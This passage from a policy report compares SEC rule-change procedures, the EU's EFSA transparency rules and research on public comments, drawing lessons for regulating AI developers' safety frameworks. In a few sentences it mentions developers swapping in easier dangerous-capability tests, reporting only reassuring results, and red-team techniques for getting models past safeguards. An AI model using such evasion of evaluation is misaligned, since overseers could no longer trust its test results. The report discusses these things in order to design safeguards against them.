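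| 45 | The SEC must approve the change, disapprove it or open proceedings to consider disapproval |
| 90 | Latest date for that step, if the SEC publishes reasons for needing longer or the exchange agrees |
| 180 | The SEC must finish any proceedings and decide |
| 240 | Final limit, if the SEC extends the proceedings on the same terms |

When the SEC opens proceedings, it must tell the exchange why it might refuse and offer the exchange a hearing. It can also take more comments. In July 2026, in a case about a clearing agency, the SEC asked for comments by August 4 and rebuttals by August 18, which gave people two weeks to answer one another.

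The SEC must approve a rule change if it finds the change consistent with the Act, and must otherwise disapprove it. The Act's aims include protecting investors and the public interest, so commenters have more room to argue about policy than people who protest a robotaxi plan in California. But section 19(b) expressly requires the SEC to reply in writing only to the Treasury Secretary, on certain rules about government securities. Other commenters have to rely on the SEC's general obligation to justify its decisions in court.

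### When the SEC misses the deadline

In November 2025 the SEC announced that proposals from 14 organisations were automatically approved by law because the agency hadn't acted in time, according to Learn Laws' *SEC Deems Approved Rule Changes from Multiple Exchanges on Colocation Services* (2025). The subjects included options on some commodity funds and services for traders who keep their computers in an exchange's data centre. The approvals took effect in October and November, so the SEC probably missed the deadlines because of that autumn's government shutdown.

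The SEC must reject a rule if it remains unsure after review whether the rule meets the legal standard, but the rule takes effect if the SEC does not decide by the deadline. That may be tolerable for data centre services, but the same approach for AI could let a weak framework take effect because the regulator was short of staff.

A law could instead keep a developer's old framework in force until the regulator decided on the new one, as California used to do with wildfire plans. The developer might then wait a long time to make a sensible change. A new developer would have no earlier framework, so the law would need another way to push the regulator to decide, such as letting the developer ask a court to order a decision.

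### The Grayscale bitcoin fund

An exchange that wants to list a new kind of fund usually has to propose a rule change. In October 2021, the exchange NYSE Arca proposed one so that it could list shares in a trust run by the investment firm Grayscale. The trust held bitcoin, but the only bitcoin funds the SEC had allowed so far held bitcoin futures, which are contracts to buy or sell bitcoin later at a set price.

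The SEC published the proposal on November 8. Later that month, Grayscale's lawyers argued in a comment letter that it would be arbitrary to allow one kind of fund and refuse the other, since both depended on the price of bitcoin. Grayscale also urged its investors to write, and the SEC received thousands of letters, most of them in favour. The SEC extended its first deadline and then opened proceedings. On June 29, 2022, 233 days after publication and a week before the final deadline, it refused the proposal because of concerns about fraud and market manipulation.

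Grayscale sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favour in August 2023. As Tierney explains, the judges found the refusal arbitrary because the SEC had treated very similar funds inconsistently. The SEC approved the listing on January 10, 2024, nearly 27 months after NYSE Arca asked for it.

Neither the thousands of letters of support nor the lawyers' letter persuaded the SEC, but the lawyers' letter put the winning argument on the record. This matters because, under the Exchange Act, a court can normally consider an objection only if someone has already raised it with the SEC. Still, the commenter who made the difference was the company with the most to gain from approval.

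Opponents of a rule can also win in court. In 2015 the Options Clearing Corporation, a clearing agency, proposed a plan for raising capital and paying dividends to the exchanges that owned it. The SEC approved the plan, and the trading firm Susquehanna challenged the approval in court. In 2017 the judges held that the SEC had relied on the corporation's own account of its evidence without making the findings the law required. The SEC reconsidered the plan and rejected it in February 2019, but by then it had been in effect for most of the four years since it was proposed. The deadlines in section 19(b) apply to the SEC's first decision, so they don't guarantee that a dispute will end quickly.

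If the law let objectors sue, an AI regulator that approved a framework by repeating the developer's conclusions could lose in court for the same reason.

### Changes that take effect on filing

An exchange can avoid the wait if its change belongs to one of these categories:

- an interpretation of an existing rule;
- a fee or other charge;
- a matter that concerns only the running of the exchange;
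- another kind of change that the SEC has added by rule, such as "non-controversial" changes, which it added in 1994, according to the SEC (2008).

The exchange decides which category applies, whereas in nuclear licensing the regulator's staff decide whether an amendment is minor enough to take effect before a hearing. The SEC still publishes the exchange's rule change and takes comments, and it can suspend the change within 60 days of the filing. If it does, it must open proceedings and decide whether to approve or disapprove the change. The suspension doesn't undo anything that happened while the change was in force.

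On March 10, 2021, the New York Stock Exchange and its sister exchanges filed new charges for connecting customers to outside data feeds, including $3,000 for one from a rival called Members Exchange. The charges took effect immediately. According to the suspension order, the SEC received no comments on the charges but suspended them. It later suspended market data fees that another exchange, MIAX, had filed that June. The SEC's staff can therefore catch a doubtful change without outside help.

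The exchanges had classified these charges correctly, because the law puts all fees on the fast track. It sorts changes by subject rather than importance, so an important fee gets the same treatment as a trivial one. If an AI law let developers make "technical updates" to their tests immediately, a company could switch to a much easier test for dangerous biological knowledge and correctly call it a technical update. Sorting changes by their effect on safety, as the nuclear rule does, would avoid this.

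An exchange can also withdraw a fee shortly before the SEC's 60-day period ends and file a nearly identical one, which takes effect at once and starts a new 60-day period. Traders lose some money if a bad fee stays in place for a few months, but a developer with a bad threshold could release a dangerous model in that time.

### The yearly numbers

The SEC's figures for 2021 come from its supporting statement. The 2024 figures come from the SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2026) and a later supporting statement:

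| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that filed | 34 | 36 |
| Proposed rule changes | 1,456 | 1,719 |
| Novel or complex (SEC estimate) | 106 | 137 |
| Withdrawn | 274 | 590 |
| Disapproved | 20 | 5 |

The SEC disapproved about 1.4 per cent of proposals in 2021 and 0.3 per cent in 2024. (The last two figures for 2024 are less certain than the others, because the footnotes in the SEC's notice still use 274 and 20.)

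Tierney studied notices in the Federal Register from 2000 to 2022 and found that 57.3 per cent announced changes that took effect on filing (the fast track), while 19.9 per cent were approvals and 3.2 per cent disapprovals. The fast track's share of proposals is probably higher, because a proposal that needs approval can produce several notices. Comparing the fast-track notices with only the approvals and disapprovals gives a rough estimate of 71 per cent.

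Exchanges withdraw far more proposals than the SEC disapproves, and some of the withdrawn proposals would probably have failed, so the low disapproval rate doesn't mean that exchanges get nearly everything they want. In August 2026, for example, Cboe BZX withdrew a proposal to list a private credit fund six weeks after the SEC opened proceedings on it. Other withdrawals are routine. The exchange GEMX withdrew a fee change on January 9, 2026, nine days after filing it, and filed a replacement the same day (SEC, 2026).

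Tierney also notes that exchanges work closely with SEC staff, who can ask them to clarify a proposal and resubmit it before the SEC publishes anything. The public can't see what changed at that stage. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by publishing both the first version of a framework it received and a summary of any changes its staff requested.

The SEC's yearly figures don't count comments, so it is unclear how many proposals attract them. The SEC posts the letters it receives on its website. On its list for January 2026, FINRA's plan to replace its rules on borrowing for day trading has a link to comments, while a fast-track change to one exchange's options rules has no link. Tierney thinks there may be too many filings for even people with money at stake to follow by hand. There were about seven per working day in 2024.

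AI frameworks wouldn't have this problem at first, but a regulator would still need to group small corrections, or people could miss the important changes.

### Arguments over speed

Exchanges used to complain that the SEC took too long. *Comment Letter on Proposed Rule 19b-6* (2001), from the options exchange ISE, said the system looked good "on paper" but was "broken" in practice. ISE wanted SEC staff to focus on legal problems and work faster. Some scholars agree. Tierney cites Schwartz, who called the process slow, complex and too risk-averse, and Mahoney, who thinks it discourages exchanges from trying new ways of trading.

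In 2001, the SEC proposed a much larger fast track. Its *Proposed Rule Changes of Self-Regulatory Organizations* would have let most trading rules take effect on filing, except for fundamental changes to how the market worked. The Investment Company Institute, a trade group for investment funds, opposed the plan. The SEC received 21 letters, many of which objected to parts of the plan, and didn't adopt it. In 2008, the SEC explained that it had to balance exchanges' need to compete against its own duty to oversee them.

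Congress created the current timetable in 2010. It gave the SEC 45 days for its first decision instead of 35, but added the rule that stops the agency from delaying publication. It also extended the fast track to fees that exchanges charge non-members. In 2019, however, the SEC proposed that fee changes in the market data plans that exchanges run jointly should no longer take effect on filing. The SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* lists letters from Fidelity, the ICI and the advocacy group Better Markets, among others. The SEC adopted the change the following year, so the public can now comment on those fees before anyone has to pay them.

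Other scholars worry more about who has influence than about speed. Hammond, whom Tierney also cites, argues that the SEC defers to the exchanges and the courts defer to the SEC, which leaves nobody properly accountable. Burton, in a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants exchanges to publish drafts and take comments before filing anything with the SEC. A frontier developer could do the same while drafting its framework, when changes would be easier to make. This would take none of the regulator's time, but the developer might ignore difficult comments unless it had to send the regulator all the comments with its answers.

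As a compromise between its two tracks, the SEC normally makes an exchange wait 30 days before putting into operation a rule change filed as non-controversial, though it can shorten the wait. If an AI law set the same delay for changes that a developer called minor, outsiders could dispute that label before the changes were in use. The regulator would also need the power to move a change to the slower track during those 30 days.

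## Food safety dossiers in the European Union: publishing studies while protecting secrets

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide, food additive or genetically modified crop in the European Union has to prove that the product is safe, mostly with studies the company pays for. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews the studies and gives a scientific opinion, and the European Commission and the member states then decide whether to allow the product. Since March 2021, EFSA has had to publish most of each new application early in its review. A company can ask to keep parts of its application secret, but it must justify each request, and EFSA decides. These rules address a problem that weakened public review of Cruise's robotaxis and PG&E's wildfire plans, where commenters couldn't see some of the evidence.

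### The glyphosate studies

Glyphosate is one of the most widely used weedkillers in the EU. In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. EFSA attributed the difference partly to studies that the cancer agency hadn't assessed. Many of these were unpublished company studies, so outsiders couldn't check whether they supported EFSA's conclusion.

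The General Court of the European Union's *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019) describes how four Green members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for the evidence in March 2016. They first requested about 1,500 studies, then narrowed the request until 75 unpublished ones remained in dispute. In December, EFSA released the raw data and results tables from those 75. It withheld the descriptions of the methods and the discussion of the results because publishing them might harm the companies' commercial interests. It thought scientists could check its work from the numbers alone.

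That was a weak argument, because a count of tumours means little to a reader who doesn't know how the laboratory kept and dosed the rats. Readers would have the same difficulty with a model's score on a hacking test if the developer published the score but not what tools the model had.

The members sued over the 12 studies they considered most important, and Monsanto, which sold glyphosate, joined the case on EFSA's side. Under EU law, commercial interests can't justify withholding information that "relates to emissions into the environment". EFSA argued that laboratory tests on rats and mice, at doses far above normal human exposure, had nothing to do with emissions. On March 7, 2019, the judges rejected this argument because farmers release glyphosate into the environment whenever they use it, and the tests were meant to find out what it does to people exposed to it. The judges also said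 it was irrelevant that outsiders might manage without the missing sections.

The same day, the Court also ruled for Anthony Tweedale, a toxicologist, in a second case. He had asked in 2014 for two toxicity studies that regulators used to set the acceptable daily intake of glyphosate, according to Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies of glyphosate*. The Court annulled EFSA's refusals and didn't order publication, but the rulings removed EFSA's main reason for secrecy. In Greenpeace's *Court rules glyphosate health risk studies must be public*, the group's food policy director called the outcome "a big step towards transparency".

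The judgments also came late. The EU had renewed its approval of glyphosate almost 15 months earlier, in December 2017, so the missing sections couldn't inform the debate over that decision. The Court's reasoning also depended on emissions into the environment, so the maker of a food additive, which isn't sprayed on fields, might still have kept its studies secret. The same reasoning would be little help to someone who wanted to read an AI developer's test results, so a law on frameworks would need its own rule about publication.

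### Registering a study before anyone knows the result

EU legislators were already working on a broader reform. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) cites a citizens' campaign to ban glyphosate as evidence of public concern about company studies. It covers applications submitted from March 27, 2021.

Under the new rules, a company that commissions a study to support a future application must promptly tell EFSA the study's title, scope, laboratory and planned dates. If the laboratory is in the EU, it must report the study separately.

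Suppose a company commissions five rat studies, the fourth finds liver damage, and the company submits only the other four. EFSA's database lists all five, and an application that leaves one out without a good reason isn't valid. The company can reapply with the missing study, but EFSA then waits six months before checking whether the new application is valid. A company that never registered a study faces the same delay.

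This system has gaps. EFSA publishes the list of registered studies only after it receives an application, so if the company drops the product before applying, the public may never hear about the liver damage. Laboratories outside the EU have to report only where an international agreement requires it.

A similar register could stop an AI developer from running several tests of a model's biological knowledge and reporting only the most reassuring result. It would reveal little dangerous information, because an entry needs only a title, a scope and dates. Developers test models constantly, though, so the duty to register would have to be limited to tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

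The rules go further when a company wants to renew an existing approval. The company must tell EFSA which studies it plans and how it will carry them out, and EFSA must invite public comments on the design before advising the company. This may be the regulation's most useful idea for AI. If outsiders could comment on the design of a developer's tests, they could point out that a test was too easy before anyone knew whether the model would pass it.

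### One application, step by step

Imagine a company that wants to sell a new protein made by fermenting a fungus. It asks EFSA to keep three details secret:

- the name of the firm that supplies its sugar;
- the temperature at which it heats the fungus;
- the amount of one ingredient that could cause allergic reactions.

The regulation has a closed list of what a company may keep secret. For most products the list covers the production process, commercial links between firms, information about suppliers, market shares or strategy, and the exact quantities in the product. Rules for particular products add a few more items, such as DNA sequences in genetically modified crops. The company must give a "verifiable justification" showing that publication could harm its interests "to a significant degree".

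Even then, the company can't hide details of its process or quantities that are relevant to judging safety. EFSA would therefore probably keep the sugar supplier confidential and publish the allergen figure. The temperature is harder to decide, because it is relevant to safety if the heat destroys a toxin but otherwise looks like an ordinary trade secret.

The company submits a complete version with its claims marked and a public version that shows where it has removed text. EFSA publishes the public version without delay once it finds the application valid, so people can start reading before anyone has settled the claims. If EFSA and the company then use all the time they have, the dispute over the claims goes like this:

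| Weeks after EFSA receives the claims | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | EFSA decides on the claims, having given the company two weeks to answer its draft decision |
| 12 | Last day for the company to ask EFSA to reconsider; if it doesn't, EFSA can publish the passages it refused to protect |
| 15 | EFSA makes its second decision |
| 17 | EFSA can publish whatever it has again refused to protect |

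The company can then go to the EU's courts. It can also withdraw the application before the final decision, in which case EFSA must keep the disputed passages secret.

EFSA must consult the public "immediately after" it publishes the non-confidential version. The regulation is unclear about whether this means the version the company first submitted or the fuller one available after EFSA rules on the confidentiality claims. Consulting on the first version saves up to four months, but commenters might never see the allergen figure. An AI regulator could take comments on the first version and briefly reopen the comment period if it later released something important.

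At this stage, EFSA consults the public only to find out whether other relevant data or studies exist. An allergy specialist could point to a paper the company had overlooked, but a comment objecting to factory-made protein in general would not help. EFSA can extend its normal deadline by up to seven weeks if it needs the time to consider the comments properly. It must publish the results of the consultation, but the regulation doesn't expressly require it to answer each comment.

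Companies often send more data during the review. EFSA must publish this too, subject to the same secrecy claims, but it doesn't have to hold another consultation. As with California's wildfire plans, the final evidence could differ a good deal from what the public commented on. For genetically modified food, though, the public has another 30 days to comment to the Commission after EFSA publishes its opinion, so people can respond to the regulator's reasoning as well as the company's.

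The regulation also protects companies even after their studies are published. Publication doesn't give competitors the right to use a study in breach of the rules on intellectual property and exclusive data, and people must agree to this before they get access. Competitors could still learn from the study, but the protection removes part of the argument for secrecy. AI developers could get similar protection for test methods that were expensive to develop.

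### When health overrides secrecy

EFSA may release confidential information when urgent action is essential to protect people, animals or the environment. It must also publish any information that forms part of its conclusions and concerns foreseeable effects on health or the environment, even if it agreed earlier to keep that information secret. It must check for such information before issuing each opinion. If EFSA concluded that the fungus was safe only when heated above a certain temperature, the company would probably lose its trade secret.

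A matching rule for AI would require the regulator to publish any finding that a model could help a novice make a pathogen and explain how that finding affected its decision on the framework, but the test itself could stay secret.

When a company applies for approval of a new pesticide substance, the member state handling the application decides the company's confidentiality claims after consulting EFSA. EFSA decides the claims itself only when the company later seeks renewal. Two companies could therefore get different answers to similar claims, although EFSA has to make arrangements to keep the decisions consistent.

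### Objections from industry and campaigners

Industry and campaigners both attacked the proposal before it became law. Cefic, the chemical industry's association, argued in *Transparency and sustainability of the EU risk assessment model* that a company couldn't give "verifiable" proof that publication would cause harm while the data was still secret. It also objected that a company whose confidentiality claim was rejected couldn't ask for an internal review. The final law partly meets both objections, because a company has to prove only potential harm and can ask EFSA to reconsider.

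The consumer group BEUC, by contrast, feared that protecting "innovative ideas" would invite abusive claims and that a proposed board of appeal for companies would delay publication of safety data, according to Food Safety News (2018). The final law has no such board, but it does protect the "innovative aspects" of a production method. An analysis held by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament warned that the proposal would give the public less access than the older laws did. The final text keeps those laws in force, so people can still request documents as Tweedale did.

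A company that thinks EFSA has published too much can ask it to reconsider, but a reader who thinks EFSA has hidden too much has no such right under this procedure. The reader has to request the document separately, and in the glyphosate case it took three years to get a judgment that way. An AI law could let commenters challenge a redaction on the same terms as the developer.

### Workload and delay

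EFSA made 518 confidentiality decisions in 2025 (EFSA, 2026), about two every working day, and a similar number in 2024. Since 2023 the agency has reorganised this work and put more resources into it to keep up. But it is unclear what share of companies' claims EFSA accepts, how many comments its consultations attract or how often a comment changes an opinion. Without those figures it is hard to tell whether EFSA is strict with companies or mostly grants their requests. An AI regulator should publish the equivalent figures every year.

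EFSA is slow. In 2025 it finished 88 per cent of its work on regulated products on time, down from 92 per cent the year before, and only 69 per cent of its work on pesticide applications. FoodNavigator's *EFSA wants to get ‘faster and smarter’* (2025) reported that food companies say its assessments put them at a "competitive disadvantage". EFSA wants to cut the time it needs by 20 per cent from 2023 levels by the end of 2027.

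The causes of delay that EFSA emphasises are poor applications, which make it stop the clock and ask for more information, and a shortage of people to assess pesticides. These have little to do with publication. EFSA (2025) also wanted to shorten the intake stage for all applications, and checking that a company has registered its studies presumably lengthens that stage somewhat. But the dispute over secrecy can run alongside the scientific review, so 17 weeks of argument need not delay the opinion by 17 weeks.

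Publishing studies hasn't won over all of EFSA's critics. In the agency's 2025 survey, satisfaction with its risk assessment was 88 per cent among partners such as national authorities and scientific experts, but 52 per cent among consumer associations, campaign groups and academics. Respondents gave some of the lowest scores to its speed and its engagement with outsiders. The survey covered risk assessment as a whole, so these critics may object more to other things about EFSA than to its handling of secrets.

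The regulation required the Commission to evaluate EFSA by March 28, 2026 and to reconsider the board of appeal. A public consultation for that evaluation drew 188 submissions, 59 from industry and 48 from public authorities, according to Food Safety News' *EFSA’s biological hazards work backed in survey* (2025).

### Evidence that could help an attacker

The regulation allows secrecy to protect personal data, normally including the names of people who carry out tests on vertebrate animals, and to prevent commercial harm. It has no exception for information that could help someone hurt people, because toxicology studies rarely contain any. The records of an AI evaluation, however, may include correct instructions for growing a pathogen or a working attack on a hospital's network. Publication can also ruin an AI test, because a developer can train its next model on the published questions,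 deliberately or by accident. Publishing a toxicology study doesn't change how rats react in the next one.

An AI law couldn't simply copy the EU's list. The food rules treat a detail's relevance to safety as a reason to publish it, but the AI details most relevant to safety may be the most dangerous to publish, such as the exact answer that convinced testers a model had crossed a threshold. The law would need a separate ground for secrecy based on the risk of misuse.

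Developers could easily abuse that ground, since almost anything about a dangerous model can sound dangerous. The EU's procedure is useful here because a company has to defend its confidentiality claims to an agency, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a developer redact its own framework. The agency would need staff who could tell a real hazard from an embarrassing result. Outsiders with security clearance could examine what remained secret, as they can in nuclear licensing.

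A developer could publish much of the useful material without danger, including the difficulty of its test tasks, its thresholds, the baseline it measures them against, and how much time and which tools the model had. The hardest cases would be the techniques that testers use to get a model past its own safeguards. Readers need to know about them to judge whether the test was serious, but attackers could use them too.

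Readers of a published study also can't tell whether the laboratory did what its report says. EFSA arranges audits of a sample of studies each year. Of the 17 audits completed in 2025, one couldn't confirm that the study had followed good laboratory practice. An AI regulator would likewise need someone to compare a developer's published results with its original records.

Ten weeks for a first decision on secrecy would be too slow for a model released as quickly as Astra. But an AI regulator could open comments on the developer's own redacted version on the first day, and it would have far fewer files to review than EFSA, at least at the beginning. It should be more careful than EFSA about what it releases later, because nobody can withdraw a recipe for a pathogen once people have downloaded it, whereas a food company whose supplier becomes public may lose some business.

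## Who comments, and how often comments change a decision

It is unclear how often comments change EFSA's opinions, but researchers have tried to measure this for American federal rules, where anyone can compare the proposal with the final text. They found that agencies often adopt commenters' wording but less often change what a rule requires. Businesses had more influence than other commenters in some studies, while mass campaigns of near-identical letters seem to have had little direct effect. Almost all of this research covers general rules, whereas a safety framework would have one applicant with far more at stake than anyone else, so outsiders' comments on it might have less influence.

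### Whose comments succeed

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, comparing what commenters wanted with how the final rules changed. Only business commenters influenced the content of the rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. Earlier studies had found little sign that business had an advantage, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*.

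Groups with little money can struggle to change a rule even when it directly affects them. Judge-Lord, in *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, hand-coded a random sample of 182 rulemakings. Tribal governments and community groups campaigning against local pollution were among the organisations least likely to get the substantive changes they wanted. Maraam Dwidar's research is more encouraging for small groups. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, she said that agencies were more likely to change rules for coalitions that included different kinds of organisation.

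The quality of a comment also matters. Kinnard (2026) found that when members of Congress sent comments to the SEC from 2010 to 2022, the agency responded more to better comments, but no more to powerful members than to others. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they valued data and technical recommendations. Good technical comments cost money to produce, which may partly explain why businesses do well.

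### Changes in wording and changes in substance

In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Commenters got a change more than half the time when they only wanted clearer language, but significantly less often when they wanted a different policy.

Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary of his results, agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will survive in court. A duty to respond therefore gives commenters a good chance of getting an answer, but they are much less likely to change the decision.

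The largest study paints a rosier picture. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used language models to split the rules into separate provisions and the comments into separate claims, then matched the two. For comments that matched a provision the agency had modified or added, they checked whether the agency had used the commenter's words or ideas:

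| | Provisions the agency modified | Provisions the agency added |
|---|---|---|
| Agency adopted the comment's wording | 10.8% | 26% |
| Agency used the idea in its own words | 11.8% | 32% |

These figures exclude comments on provisions that the agency kept unchanged, so the success rate for all comments must be lower. People who checked 70 of the language models' judgements about wording confirmed only 80 per cent of them. An agency's wording may also match a commenter's because the agency had already decided to make the change.

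In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) found a weaker connection at the EPA. They matched 70,075 comments on 36 proposed rules to particular obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions limit. The agency revised 69 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the others. But the difference was smaller between obligations in the same rule, and could have been due to chance. Most of the EPA's revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

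The researchers also separated editorial changes from substantive ones in 116 obligations that drew many comments. Organisations outnumbered individual commenters on 87 per cent of the obligations with editorial changes, but on only 57 per cent of those with substantive changes. This doesn't fit well with the idea that organisations get the important changes and individuals get the trivial ones. The finding is shaky, though, because the researchers had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it.

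Fan and Yao's software often failed to distinguish editorial changes from substantive ones, so they had to correct its labels by hand. The same difficulty would arise with safety frameworks. If a developer changed "we will pause training" to "we may pause training", only one word would differ, but the developer would no longer be committed to pausing.

The FDA follows its advisory committees much more often than this. But those committees answer questions the FDA chose to ask, while most commenters want an agency to change a text it has already written.

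### Influence that the comments don't show

Suppose an AI regulator plans to require developers to test their models every month. Before the proposal is published, a company persuades officials to change this to every six months, then submits a comment supporting the proposal. A researcher who compared the proposal with the final rule would see no change and might conclude that the company had no influence. The regulator might also weaken its proposal without talking to anyone, because it expected the company to sue.

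The opposite mistake, giving commenters too much credit, is also possible. Ten commenters may point out an error that officials had already noticed, and then appear to be the reason it was corrected.

Companies can also lobby after the comment period. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews many important rules before agencies issue them, and interest groups can ask it for changes. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 of these reviews. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Lobbying may not have caused the changes, since businesses may concentrate on rules they already expect the White House to change. An AI law could make such influence easier to see by requiring the regulator to publish records of its meetings with developers, including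 those before the comment period.

### Mass campaigns

Advocacy groups and companies sometimes write a letter and ask thousands of supporters to send it. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, covers 1,049 such campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings from 2012 to 2017. The EPA responded to the vast majority of them, but there was little consistent connection between what the campaigns asked for and what the rules said.

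Ordinary people rarely start mass comment campaigns. Of the 691 campaigns Prasad counted in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*, environmental groups sponsored 411 and industry sponsored 198. The average letter had 223 words, which leaves little room for technical evidence.

A campaign may still help indirectly. Judge-Lord's *Conclusion* to his study of pressure campaigns suggests that they work mainly by attracting Congress's attention. Coalitions with support from more members of Congress were more likely to win. Publicity could explain part of this, because a controversial rule attracts both letters and politicians.

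Agencies have good reason not to treat comments as votes, because commenters aren't a representative sample of the public. In an earlier dispute over net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) said it was "informed by the views of nearly 4 million commenters", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, but the agency didn't respond to specific comments.

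Public opinion is relevant to some questions about AI frameworks, such as how much risk of catastrophe people would accept for a more useful model. A regulator that wants to know what most people think would do better to survey a random sample than to count the comments it receives.

### Fake comments and machine-written comments

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and received 22 million to 25 million comments, by different counts. New York's Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed. A 19-year-old college student had submitted another 7.7 million supporting net neutrality, using software-generated names.

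The fake comments made it pointless to count who was for or against the repeal, but the FCC could still answer arguments. Its decision, unusually, cited individual comments, and the researcher Cassandra Handan-Nader traced about 1,200 links between those comments and the FCC's answers. Spangher and colleagues found many more links when they included answers to arguments that several people had made. Even so, the FCC engaged with only a tiny fraction of the comments individually.

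In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended that agencies consider using software to find identical comments, and publishing one example with the number received. It also said people should be able to ask an agency to remove a comment falsely submitted in their name. Both ideas would suit an AI regulator, but the software works best when the comments are nearly the same. A language model can write 10,000 comments that make one argument in different words, or 10,000 that make different arguments. The second would be worse for a regulator with a duty to respond, because the regulator would have to work out which arguments were serious.

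For now, machine-written comments seem poor substitutes for human ones. When Spangher and colleagues asked language models to criticise proposed rules, only 18 to 30 per cent of the feedback matched what people had written. The models tended to make general points without citations or personal experience. For most models, the feedback agreed most often with government and industry commenters and least often with labour unions. Telling a model to adopt a particular person's point of view didn't solve the problem.

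A person could still use a model to understand a long framework and then write her own comment. Arsenault and Kreps (2026) point out in *Whose voice counts?* that this could make commenting easier for people without specialist knowledge. It could also widen the gap between them and experienced groups if those groups use the models better.

At least seven federal agencies have also reported using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool for this, and that former officials have warned that courts could overturn decisions that rely on such tools.

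An AI regulator would have an extra reason for caution, because it might use a developer's own model to summarise criticism of that developer's framework. Its staff could read every comment from an identified organisation or expert, and use software mainly to group the rest by argument. It could then publish the groups so that commenters could check whether the software had misunderstood them. It would need to answer each argument only once, since agencies already answer similar comments together.

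### Comments on AI policy

In February 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan, a statement of what the Trump administration intended to do about AI. It took comments until March 15 and received 10,068. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort them:

| Commenters | Comments |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 16 |
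| Smaller technology companies and venture capital firms | 249 |
| Everyone else, including individuals, universities and trade associations | 9,318 |
| Discarded as off-topic, vague or not serious | 485 |

Technology companies mostly wanted light regulation and American leadership in AI, while other organisations put more emphasis on safety, accountability and civil liberties. Anthropic was the only large company to make safety a central demand. It wanted the government to require tests of powerful models if evidence showed that the models posed critical risks to national security.

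The White House published the plan on July 23. IAPP's *AI in every home* compared it with the 755 comments from organisations. The plan included several things many of them wanted, such as AI education, more energy for data centres and cooperation between government and industry. It left out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI, which were also common requests. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented had raised copyright. The plan also made fighting "woke AI" a high priority, though only a few organisations had mentioned it.

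In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used software to compare the topics in the comments with those in the plan. They concluded that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns and gave less attention to individuals' concerns about the effect of AI on their lives.

The companies' comments may not have persuaded the White House. President Trump had ordered officials in January to remove barriers to American AI leadership, so the officials may have already agreed with the companies before reading any comments. The White House asked for ideas before publishing any text, so there is no public draft to compare with the final plan. The plan wasn't a binding rule, so the usual duty to answer significant comments didn't apply.

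California used a better procedure on a smaller scale. Its working group on frontier AI policy published a draft report in March 2025 and received over 60 submissions. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), universities, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. The group summarised the criticism in its final report and explained how it had responded. The report was only advice, but a regulator could use the same procedure for a developer's framework.

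How a government asks for comments also affects who replies. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared AI consultations in three countries. Individuals made up 74 per cent of respondents in the United States and 36 per cent in Australia, but only one individual replied in Colombia. The researchers attributed the differences partly to how each government publicised and designed its consultation.

Tran and colleagues examined the evidence commenters provided in 40 federal requests for comment on AI. Of 13,698 comments, they kept the 2,664 that seemed substantive. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses.

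This weakens the argument that only companies can contribute technical evidence on AI. But a comment that cites many sources can still be wrong, and the researchers couldn't tell whether any of the evidence influenced an agency. Comments on one developer's framework would also depend heavily on that developer's test results, which a university couldn't cite unless the developer or the regulator published them.

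### How much time comment takes

Comment periods are usually a small part of the time it takes to make a federal rule. In 2009 GAO examined 16 rules that had taken about four years on average. A 60-day comment period would have been about 4 per cent of that. The share is larger when the decision is quicker. The White House took comments on the AI Action Plan for 37 of the 167 days between requesting them and publishing the plan, or 22 per cent. For Cruise's second robotaxi application, comment periods took up 28 per cent of the time.

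AI frameworks would need quicker decisions than most federal rules, so the comment period would probably take up a larger share of the total decision time. It would still be much shorter than a contested nuclear hearing.

Answering comments can take longer than collecting them, but the time is hard to measure separately because officials are also revising the rule and analysing its costs. Officials' fear of losing in court adds to the work. GAO reported in 2012 that workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average to issue. Officials and experts blamed procedural requirements, changing priorities and the high standard of evidence courts required.

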